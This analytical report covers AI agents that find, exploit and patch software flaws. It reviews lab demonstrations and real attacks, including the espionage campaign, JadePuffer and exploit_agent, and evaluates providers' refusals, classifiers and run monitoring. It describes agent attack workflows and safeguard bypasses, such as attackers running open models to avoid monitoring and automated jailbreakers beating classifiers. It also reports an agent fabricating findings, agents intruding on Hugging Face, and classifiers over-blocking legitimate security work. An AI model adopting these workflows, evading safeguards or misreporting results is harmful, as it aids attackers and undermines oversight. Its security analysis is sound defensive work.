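On 27 October 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research model had found flaws in five widely used systems and built working attacks on them. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) calls these attacks "attack chains" because most combine several steps, each of which makes the next possible. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with public records.

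| Software | What the attack achieved | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Ran code on a Mac after one visit to a web page | Google credits Anthropic and Claude for some fixes |
| Safari | Let a website read the user's data from other sites | Apple credits Anthropic and Claude |
| Android | Copied data from a locked phone, given physical access | None found |
| Windows | Crashed a server over the network | A record of the flaw that names no finder |
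| Linux | Took administrator control of a server over the network | A record of the flaw and a patch |

The model built all five in a laboratory, and Anthropic says vendors fixed every flaw before it published. Anthropic also says it reported 62 critical or high-severity Chrome flaws, which Google has since fixed. This is good evidence that the flaws were real and serious.

Outsiders can't check how much of the work the model did alone. Anthropic says the attacks needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News points out that the company does not break down what people did at each step. Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi*, an Italian news report, says that Anthropic's researchers tested the model on complex software for several months, using a platform that ran many agents in parallel. Some agents read code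 while others looked for routes to protected data or ways around a program's restrictions. The model also had reverse-engineering tools for software whose source code was not available.

Experts therefore built the scaffold and chose the software, even if they did little afterwards. For the threat model, it matters whether they also picked out promising leads or helped agents that got stuck. If they did neither, a novice with the same AI model and platform might have got similar results.

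According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic's main lesson for defenders is that a working exploit is more useful than a vague report, because it shows how much harm a flaw can do and helps developers decide what to fix first. The company proposes running this kind of search every time developers change their code, to catch flaws before release. It has also given more security professionals access to its strongest models.

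### A workflow that keeps the researcher

A month earlier, the security company Quarkslab had published a demonstration with a much more open account of the human role. In *From AI Agents to RCE*, Lair (2026) describes a workflow he tested on FreeRDP, an open-source program for using another computer remotely. The agents found two flaws that together let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

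The workflow has five stages. Software first maps the code and divides it into parts, and agents then analyse those parts for possible flaws. In the third stage, they sort the candidates and write small programs to test whether each flaw is real. The last two stages combine flaws and build the exploit. A researcher checks every important step, directs the investigation and decides which leads to pursue further.

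Lair gives two reasons for keeping a person involved. A system that decides everything itself produces only a conclusion, and someone then has to redo much of the work to check it. False leads also waste people's time. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the share of security reports that were real fell from above 15% to below 5%. About a fifth of the reports in 2025 were machine-generated noise. Many seemed plausible and cited real code, so volunteers spent hours dismissing each one, and the reporting programme eventually closed.

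For Lair, the scarce resource is the researcher's attention, so the agents filter candidates before a person sees them. But Quarkslab never intended to run the workflow unattended, so its success shows what an expert can do with the agents, not that the agents needed a person.

### Forty exploits under a token limit

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, security researcher Heelan (2026) took the person out of the loop and limited the agents' tokens instead. He built the agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They had to exploit a zero-day vulnerability that another of his agents had found in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. There was no public exploit to copy, so they read the source code, debugged, and used trial and error.

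Heelan set six scenarios, with different defences switched on and different goals for the exploit. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits, though all for the same flaw.

Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a run that used the full 30 million cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most scenarios took less than an hour. The hardest, which combined several modern defences, took GPT-5.2 50 million tokens and just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, $150 would pay a skilled person for an hour and a half of work.

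A program ran each exploit and checked whether it did something that QuickJS normally can't do, such as making a network connection, so no person had to judge the results.

Heelan argues that tokens could become the limiting factor for any task where an agent can search for a solution without human help and has a fast, accurate and automatic way to check what it finds. Exploit development meets both conditions. As his scenarios got harder, he could keep finding solutions by using more tokens, and he reached the limit of his budget before the models reached the limit of their ability. He concludes that a group's capacity to develop exploits and break into networks may soon depend on how many tokens it can process over time rather than how many hackers it employs.

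The argument is strongest for work an attacker can do offline. Heelan says his experiments provide less evidence about work inside a live network, where one mistake can end the operation. He suggests watching the market for agents that maintain companies' online systems, because those agents can also make mistakes that a retry can't undo, such as deleting a live database. If companies sell such agents successfully, the same models can probably handle more of an intrusion.

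His results also come from an easy target by industry standards. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. Anthropic's attack on Chrome has since removed much of the doubt about whether models can handle larger programs, but it is still unclear whether extra tokens increase success there at a predictable rate. Extra tokens made almost no difference for the two open models in the joint testing exercise, so the argument holds only for models that can use them.

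The exploits got past the defences only through gaps that human experts already use. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a security researcher's blog post from April 2026, argues that agents make defences that are tedious to bypass useless, because agents can keep improving an exploit on their own. That goes too far as a general claim, since standard defences stopped most of the exploits in ExploitGym.

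Heelan would like AI companies to report how many billions of tokens they used to attack a hard target, such as the Linux kernel, and how many exploits they produced, even if there were none. A result of zero would be informative because readers would know how much computation had gone into the attempt.

### An outside check on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's earlier claims about Claude Mythos Preview also rested largely on demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues explain that the company had the model find and exploit zero-days because no public benchmark was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, which Anthropic had described together.

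Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index and plotted models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, but that comparison relied partly on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview.

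Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for its models at the time, through a programme that helps organisations secure their software. The increase may therefore reflect more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

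The curl project is a partial test of this, because its developers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the earlier tools. One heavily checked project can't settle the question, though, since there may have been little left to find.

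Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear, but is probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. It attributes the reduction in false alarms partly to the model's skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. An agent that is better at exploiting flaws can therefore check its own findings more reliably.

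The review came out four months before the October model, so it can't show how far that model improved on this. Its index also depends on benchmarks, so it supports the general claim of a jump in ability but doesn't show how independently the model worked in any one demonstration.

### Writing patches automatically

Defenders can use the same loop. An agent writes a patch, reruns the attack to see if the attack still works, and runs the program's ordinary tests to see if anything else broke. Anthropic says the same general improvements made Mythos Preview better at both exploiting and patching flaws.

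The largest organised attempt was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, a January 2026 blog post, 42 teams competed to build systems that find flaws and write patches without human help. Lair notes that these systems were designed for programs that already had a fuzzing harness. This software feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs and records what breaks, which supplies much of the execution feedback. The part of FreeRDP that Quarkslab examined had no harness, which is one reason Lair did not use one of these systems.

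Later work suggests that passing the available checks is a poor guide to whether a patch is good. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex flaws in real software. The models either wrote a patch in one try, revised it using a validator's feedback, or explored freely. The researchers also varied how accurate and complete the instructions were. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior.

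Both models had a low success rate in all these conditions. The researchers had predicted that more than 30% of attempts would leave the flaw in place or create a new one, and the results were worse than they expected. Patches often blocked only some of the routes to the flaw, or passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to do damage or hide a flaw than to fix it, and that skilled engineers need to supervise it.

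Ordinary patches may turn out better, since the study chose hard flaws and sometimes gave the models misleading information. But part of the difficulty comes from the task itself, because a patch has to close every route an attacker could use, including those for which nobody has written a test. An exploit needs only one route that works, and running it shows whether it does. The smart-contract agents in *CyberChainBench* also did much worse at repair than at exploitation.

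In November 2026, Anthropic and an internal research model found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware (the software that starts a server's hardware). Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use, giving attackers time to study it.

### How much human help remains

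The amount of human help varied widely across these cases.

| Demonstration | Who chose the target | Who judged success | Who fixed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks, October 2026 | Researchers | Laboratory tests, then the software makers | Mostly the model, by the company's account |
| FreeRDP | Researcher | Researcher, after agents filtered the candidates | Agents, with the researcher's guidance |
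| QuickJS | Researcher | Automatic test | Agents |
| Firefox | Researchers | Test of whether the exploit could read and write a file | The model, over several hundred runs |
| Chrome, with Claude Opus | Operator | Operator | The model, with constant steering |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Organisers | Competition scoring | The competing systems |
| Six patches | Researchers | Researchers | The models, sometimes with a validator's feedback |

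People chose the target in every demonstration. When software could judge success, they were least involved in fixing failures, and the QuickJS experiment is the clearest example. Heelan used his expertise to create the scenarios and the automatic test, but neither the debugging nor the final check required him. He has published his code, so people without his skills can reuse that preparation.

Finding flaws in large numbers still takes defenders a lot of human work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck. Over six months, the company's models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws in important open-source projects, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Attackers need reviewers less because they can try each candidate on a copy of the software and keep whatever works, without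 worrying about sending volunteers too many false reports.

That shortcut depends on a visible sign of success, which some flaws don't give. A logic bug makes a program break one of its own unwritten rules, such as who may see what, and usually causes no crash for a tool to detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs and found that the simplest worked best.

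A test designed by the agent itself is a poor substitute for a reliable checker. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?* describes a weekend spent asking Claude Code to find flaws in real software and test its findings. Claude Code still reported false flaws, in one case because its test effectively assumed the flaw existed. Newer models are much stronger, but a test like that will mislead them too.

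## Reports of real attacks

Reports of real attacks show what criminals and spies have done with agents, rather than what agents can do when researchers run them. Attackers don't publish their methods or failures, so investigators have to reconstruct both. For the threat model, the most useful thing to learn from each case is whether a person, the agent or nobody fixed the output that didn't work.

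### How investigators learn what an agent did

AI companies log users' requests to their models and the tool results that the models read. These logs can show failed steps as well as successful ones, but each company's logs cover only work done through its own models. An attacker can use another company's model or run an open one. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google suspects that one China-linked group ran open models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which kept its prompts away from AI companies' monitoring.

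Sometimes an attacker leaves a server open to the internet, and investigators find instructions, exploits, stolen data and even trajectories on it. This is often the most detailed evidence, but it comes only from attacks where someone made a mistake. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a server on which an agent had accidentally exposed its operator's entire home directory by starting a file-sharing program there. The record still had gaps because the operator had already deleted some files.

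Other evidence comes from victims' machines. Investigators infer that a model was involved from the speed of the attack or from code comments that explain every step, which models tend to write and human attackers rarely do. Code without such comments may still come from a model. Evidence from victims also overstates how often attacks succeed, because an attempt that fails at the first step leaves few traces, and investigators may not look for them.

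None of these records measures human work directly. If an operator spends an afternoon debugging an exploit on another computer, an AI company's logs show only a gap between two requests.

### An agent whose results people had to check

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by what it calls a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group built a scaffold around Claude Code and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

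Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, which is good evidence that nobody was directing each action. The percentage is less certain, because Anthropic does not define the unit of work and could see only how the group used Claude. Anything the operators did with other tools would be missing from the logs, which would make the human share look too small.

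People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, when to use stolen login details to reach further machines, and which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw, write an exploit, test it and use it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review. In both examples, people account for between about 1% and 14% of the time.

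The agent did at least some of the testing itself. It ran its exploits, checked whether the target sent a signal back, and used the responses to judge whether the flaw was exploitable. But it often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

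Of these errors, mistakes about login details are easier to fix than mistakes about whether a document is secret or valuable. A simple program can test whether login details work by trying them, but software can't readily judge a document, so a person may have to read it. The agent tried stolen login details on many systems, so when it reported bad ones, it had either skipped the test or misreported the result. CyberInsider reports that Google later found an attacker's exposed server with a dashboard that could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

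The group wrote little new hacking software. It relied overwhelmingly on free, widely used penetration-testing tools and wrote code mostly to connect them to Claude. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, so people may have done much of the later spying.

### Exploits that nobody repaired

In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid username and password bypass two-factor authentication, the second login check, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems.

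Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think the model was its own Gemini. The exploit script contained long teaching-style comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These signs suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't show whether an agent ran it.

Accounts differ on why the attack did not go ahead. Google's report says the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered. Both may be true. If errors did interfere, the criminals probably had not tested the exploit properly, even though the target was free software that they could have installed on their own machines. Testing would also have been simple, since they only needed to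 see whether the exploit got past the second check.

The same report describes other groups that took testing more seriously. A North Korean group called APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Other attackers tried out agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, which Google interprets as an effort to make AI-written exploits more reliable before using them. Google also observes that attackers, like everyone else, most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting.

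Untested exploits circulated publicly in October 2026 after the developers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two serious flaws on 21 October. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

Anyone could have installed an unpatched copy of PHP and tried these exploits, so their failure is better evidence about the people who published them than about what agents can do. People who want attention can publish a plausible draft without running it. Working exploits are probably underrepresented among the published ones, because anyone who plans to use one has good reason to keep it private.

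The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that an attacker used the PHP flaws to break into a European government body and reach password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and the secrets behind its two-factor authentication. The attack showed signs of agent use, but these don't establish that an agent wrote or debugged the exploit.

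### An agent that changed targets instead

The server that Unit 42 found provides a rare record of an agent failing. Its operator, a Chinese-speaking hacker, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek in an open-source scaffold called Hermes Agent. In one session on 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 Langflow systems online. The exploit failed because the targets lacked the settings it required.

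The agent then concluded that Langflow was a poor target. It compared how many systems ran each of ten other kinds of product, looked for popular exploits published that year and chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. The search had found about 25,000 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. The exploit failed on those too, because it needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in. The agent looked for such a form on more than 50 other systems and found none, and the record ends there.

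This agent responded to feedback by looking for other targets. That was sensible, because its exploits were not broken and no edit to them would have changed the targets' settings. Each failure also mattered little, because the agent didn't need to break into any particular system.

The same operator had more success by hand.

| Software | Who ran the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | Failed |
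| n8n | Agent | Failed |
| Citrix NetScaler | Operator | Data taken from three organisations |
| Marimo | Operator | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat | Operator | Attempts on nine servers, no confirmed success |
| Windows VPN software | Operator | Attempts on three systems, no confirmed success |

The operator had also copied a published exploit for a seventh product, made by Palo Alto Networks itself, but the code could not have worked and there is no sign that anyone ran it.

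The agent and the human attacked different flaws, and the agent's results come from a single session, so the comparison is not a fair test of one against the other. Still, Unit 42's conclusions go further than its evidence. It describes the workflow as a functional end-to-end capability and says the agent failed by a narrow margin, since systems with weaker settings would have been open to attack, but the agent looked for such systems and found none. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, but an ordinary script could have checked the versions of 40 servers just as fast.

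### Agents that fixed their own errors

Google's September 2026 report describes an attack in which agents did the troubleshooting. A criminal, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there using a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. In under six hours, the agents stole thousands of login details belonging to other organisations. SiliconANGLE says troubleshooting ran without an operator, and CyberInsider says the agents resolved errors in real time. Neither outlet reports how many errors there were or how hard they were to fix. Google's researchers considered the operation's speed and independence new, but not its techniques.

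On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig published its analysis of an attack it named JadePuffer, which it considers the first publicly documented ransomware operation that an agent carried out. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the agent failed to log in as an administrator, worked out why, wrote a correction and ran it within 31 seconds. When a service replied in an unexpected data format, the agent rewrote the part of its program that read the reply.

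These are clear examples of an agent repairing its own errors on a live target, though both faults were fairly easy because a refused login and an unexpected format show up immediately. The attack used known flaws, including one from 2021, and an administrator's password for the database. SC Media reports that Sysdig could not determine where the password came from, only that it did not come from the victim's machine. A person may have supplied it, in which case the agent did not carry out the whole attack.

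The largest case is an August 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program. PaperCut released emergency patches for two flaws on 27 August, after attackers had begun to exploit them. Four days later, another attacker launched a campaign using hundreds of agents. GreyNoise, a company that monitors malicious internet traffic, found that this attacker first got the exploit working in a private laboratory and then used the agents to attack real servers. The agents broke into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. In at least 12 cases, the attacker rapidly gained control of the accounts that manage a whole network, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

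The attacker debugged on a copy before attacking live targets, as theory and the experiments had suggested attackers would. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by the security company Blackpoint Cyber, adds that the attacker's software could work on 200 targets at once and retry the failed ones for up to 100 rounds, keeping its successes between rounds. Blackpoint found no novel technique and concludes that AI's main effect was to reduce the human effort of research, debugging and retrying across hundreds of systems.

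The success rate is unknown. Blackpoint Cyber counted more than 500 systems in the campaign's target set. A rate of 440 successes out of 500 would be extraordinary, but the two companies may have counted different things, and the set may have included only systems that looked vulnerable. It is also unclear whether a person or an agent did the debugging in the laboratory. The attacker had tried to spare organisations in 28 countries, but the agents broke into some of them.

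Attackers have also built a feedback loop into malware. Google's May report describes PromptSpy, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, receives instructions on where to tap or swipe, and carries them out. The loop lets the program navigate different screens, but the model does not repair any code. Google says it has disabled the attacker's accounts and found no apps containing PromptSpy in its store.

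### exploit_agent

In September 2026, Google had evidence of agents that corrected their own errors during attacks but said it had seen nothing fully autonomous. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets, while CyberInsider reports only the narrower claim that Google had seen no pipeline that both discovered and exploited zero-days without human help.

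Two months later, Google announced that it had found an autonomous pipeline running on an exposed server. The pipeline was a group of agents called exploit_agent, which used several language models, some run locally and others from leading AI companies. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, inferred what flaw the patch had fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no person involved.

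The system targeted n-days, not zero-days, so it would not contradict the September statement as CyberInsider reports it. N-days are easier to find because the patch shows where to look. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), Google thinks attackers may get more from their models by exploiting n-days than by hunting for unknown flaws. N-days can still do a lot of harm, since a patch protects only those who have installed it.

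Little is known about the victims. Data on the server suggests that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator probably speaks Russian, because the comments in a configuration file are in Russian. One comment is an instruction to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat." It reads like a coding assistant's advice to its user. If it is, a model helped build the system as well as run it, although Google has not suggested this.

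Otto's account doesn't give the number of victims or a success rate, but there is some evidence that the system worked at least once. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that the attacker had used language models to automate the process up to and including gaining unauthorised access to organisations. The server also held stolen data, but some or all of it may have come from other attacks, because the server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server. The operator may also still have been testing the system, which is described as a "pilot" in a comment in the configuration file.

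The published descriptions list exploit_agent's steps up to running the exploit but don't cover what happened when an exploit failed, so it is unclear whether the agent repaired its code. In the same interview, Vanderlee said that agents now troubleshoot errors, but she was describing agents in general. If exploit_agent revised its failed exploits, it was a complete feedback loop operating against real targets. If it ran each draft once and moved on, it was closer to resampling across many websites, and its success would have depended mostly on how often the first draft worked. Google could settle this by publishing the log of a run in which an exploit failed.

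Otto describes the operation as an attack run entirely by AI, with no person involved at any stage. That goes further than the sentence he quotes from Google, which covers only discovery and exploitation. Someone had to set up the server and pay for or steal access to the models. It is also unclear who ran the scripts intended for use after a break-in. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious in Information Age, saying that the system could get from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step.

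Some agents have broken into real systems without a criminal directing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Otto notes that the incident did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

### Old techniques, noisy agents and interested parties

Sceptics point out that agents mostly repeat old attacks. Google agrees that the mechanics have not changed and that attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. The spying campaign used free tools, JadePuffer used a five-year-old flaw, and exploit_agent used flaws only after somebody else had found them. The security company Expel argues in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that ordinary precautions still work against attacks like JadePuffer, and that a human remains responsible for what the agent does.

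This is a good argument against panic, but it leaves out who does the debugging. Someone still has to adapt an old exploit when a login fails or a server replies in an unexpected format. If an agent does that, a less skilled attacker can use old techniques, and a skilled one can use them on hundreds of systems at once. Costello expects both effects to be uneven. He thinks government-backed groups will keep their advantage in long, sophisticated operations, while smaller criminal groups will save on work that used to require a specialist.

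Google says that current agent-based attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This makes them less useful against well-defended targets. It also biases the evidence, because investigators are more likely to find clumsy operations than careful ones. The known cases may therefore understate, by an unknown amount, what the best attackers can do.

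Agents have become common despite their noise. Markovic reports that Google has seen attackers use several open-source penetration-testing agents in real intrusions, and that these agents can exploit simple flaws and adapt their tactics to the target's responses. On 13 November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about one such agent, ARTEX, reporting that attackers have used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The FBI has no product to sell, so its alert is useful evidence that attackers have adopted these tools, but it does not show that the tools work without help.

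Most of the other evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Google, Palo Alto Networks, GreyNoise, Blackpoint Cyber and Sysdig all sell security products or services, and new kinds of attack increase demand for them. Unit 42's report ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products that protect against the attacks it describes. Anthropic's position is more mixed, since it reports that criminals misused its own product but also argues that defenders need that product. Expel sells security services too but reached a sceptical conclusion, so a commercial interest doesn't always lead to alarm.

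The specific findings in these reports are more reliable than the headlines. A count of compromised servers, a logged sequence of commands, or a failed login followed by a corrected one is hard to exaggerate by much. The same is true of findings that weaken a company's own story, such as the false results described in Anthropic's report and the failed attacks in Unit 42's. Headline terms such as "first", "autonomous" and "end-to-end" depend on definitions that each company chooses.

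Broader statistics don't yet show how much agents have changed attacks. According to Otto, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. One would expect such a rise if agents were making exploits easier to produce, but a single month is a small sample, and the count doesn't separate exploits written by models from those written by people.

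## Interrupting the loop at the model provider

When an attacker uses a commercial model, every draft, error message and revision passes through the model provider's servers. The provider can break the feedback loop by refusing to write or repair the code, refusing to run it, running it without a network connection, limiting the number of attempts, stopping a suspicious run, or closing the account.

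### Refusing to write or repair the code

A provider can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also add a classifier, a separate AI system that checks the conversation and blocks what looks dangerous.

Wang and colleagues ran the main test on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, without filters, and training alone stopped little. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks (4%) and GLM-5.1 refused 23 (3%). But GPT-5.4 refused more than half of Air and colleagues' self-replication runs, so its refusals seem to depend heavily on the task or its wording.

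OpenAI's default filters stopped far more. GPT-5.5 had written 120 successful exploits without them, but it wrote none when Wang and colleagues switched them back on. In 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked the agent before it had used any tools. In the rest, the agent got an average of 4.4 requests through and never got beyond studying the target. Its successful runs without filters had averaged about 257 model calls.

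This experiment is the most direct measurement of a provider's filters against exploit writing. But the agent used the default prompt and did not disguise its purpose, so the result applies to people who ask openly. The result also gives some idea of how the filters affect legitimate work, because the benchmark is legitimate research and the filters blocked all of it.

Repair is particularly hard to police, because fixing malware and fixing an accounting program take much the same skill. Anthropic wants the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block malware debugging but allow ordinary debugging and the repair of known flaws. The classifiers therefore have to distinguish programs by purpose, although an error such as a refused connection may look the same in either case. They also block exploit development and penetration testing, although security professionals do both every day. Anthropic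 regards some other security work, such as scanning public systems, as low-risk but still blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin.

Training a model to refuse more has a similar drawback. In Anthropic's tests of hacking requests in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

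Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place when a classifier flags a request. Anthropic tells users when this happens. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model.

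Routing replaces the stronger model with Opus 4.8, but the loop continues because Opus 4.8 can still read an error and revise a program within its own safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, reports that the model does almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because the classifiers consistently intervene.

The benefit of routing depends on how much the two models differ in hacking ability. Anthropic tested its models, with safeguards off, on writing exploits for known Firefox flaws. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 98.0% of 250 trials and Claude Opus 5 in 52.4%. Opus 4.8 would probably score lower than Opus 5, since Anthropic found it weaker at hacking overall.

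At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure includes correct blocks and covers every subject, not just hacking, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. But most of the flagged sessions were probably harmless. For example, if the classifiers flagged 50 of every 1,000 sessions and one of the 1,000 was malicious, at least 49 of the 50 flags would be mistakes.

A small test by seconds0, an anonymous blogger, suggests that many of the mistaken blocks concerned biology and chemistry. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions but none of the 15 on computer security. A sample of 15 can't rule out a block rate as high as 18% for computer security questions, and exam questions are a poor stand-in for debugging.

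The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users should compare this drawback with the realistic alternative: without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have released Fable to the public, and users would have had Opus 4.8 for all sessions instead of about 5% of them.

Soon after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from reporting. On 12 June, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

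Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. One company's founder told Axios that the interventions were part of why his users wanted to rely less on Claude. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports a further drop of about 60% in early tests of Fable 5.2. If the two figures measure the same thing, cybersecurity blocks have fallen by about 84% since Fable 5.

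Some of that fall comes from a change in Anthropic's rules rather than greater accuracy. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 restricted. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

### Stopping a run partway through

A request that looks harmless at the start of a run may look harmful fifty steps later, so providers also check conversations as they develop. Anthropic's system for Fable 5.1 has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes as it processes text, screens all traffic for signs of hacking. Anything it flags goes to a larger classifier, and both results determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic weighted the classifier's training examples towards long agent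 runs because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

Longer runs give a detector more chances to block an attack. Claude Mythos Preview's successful runs on ExploitGym averaged 225 calls. If each call in a malicious run of that length had an independent 2% chance of triggering a block, the retry formula gives a 99% chance of at least one block. Real detection errors are correlated, so the true probability would be lower. Newer models that finish in fewer calls would also give the detector fewer chances.

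For the same reason, legitimate users are more likely to be interrupted during long agent runs than during short conversations. If one harmless call in 1,000 triggers a block, a conversation of ten calls has a 1% chance of interruption, and an agent run of 300 calls has a 26% chance. An interruption late in a run is also more disruptive, because the weaker model has to take over a half-finished task.

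Anthropic tests these safeguards with an attacker that has its own feedback loop. A language model without safeguards tries to get help from the protected model on tasks such as encrypting files on a practice machine. It can make up to 400 calls, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. An automated check then determines whether it achieved its goal. SC Media reports a success rate of 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes most of the tasks as simple and unrepresentative of real hacking, and says it had not yet seen such bypasses succeed on more complex tasks.

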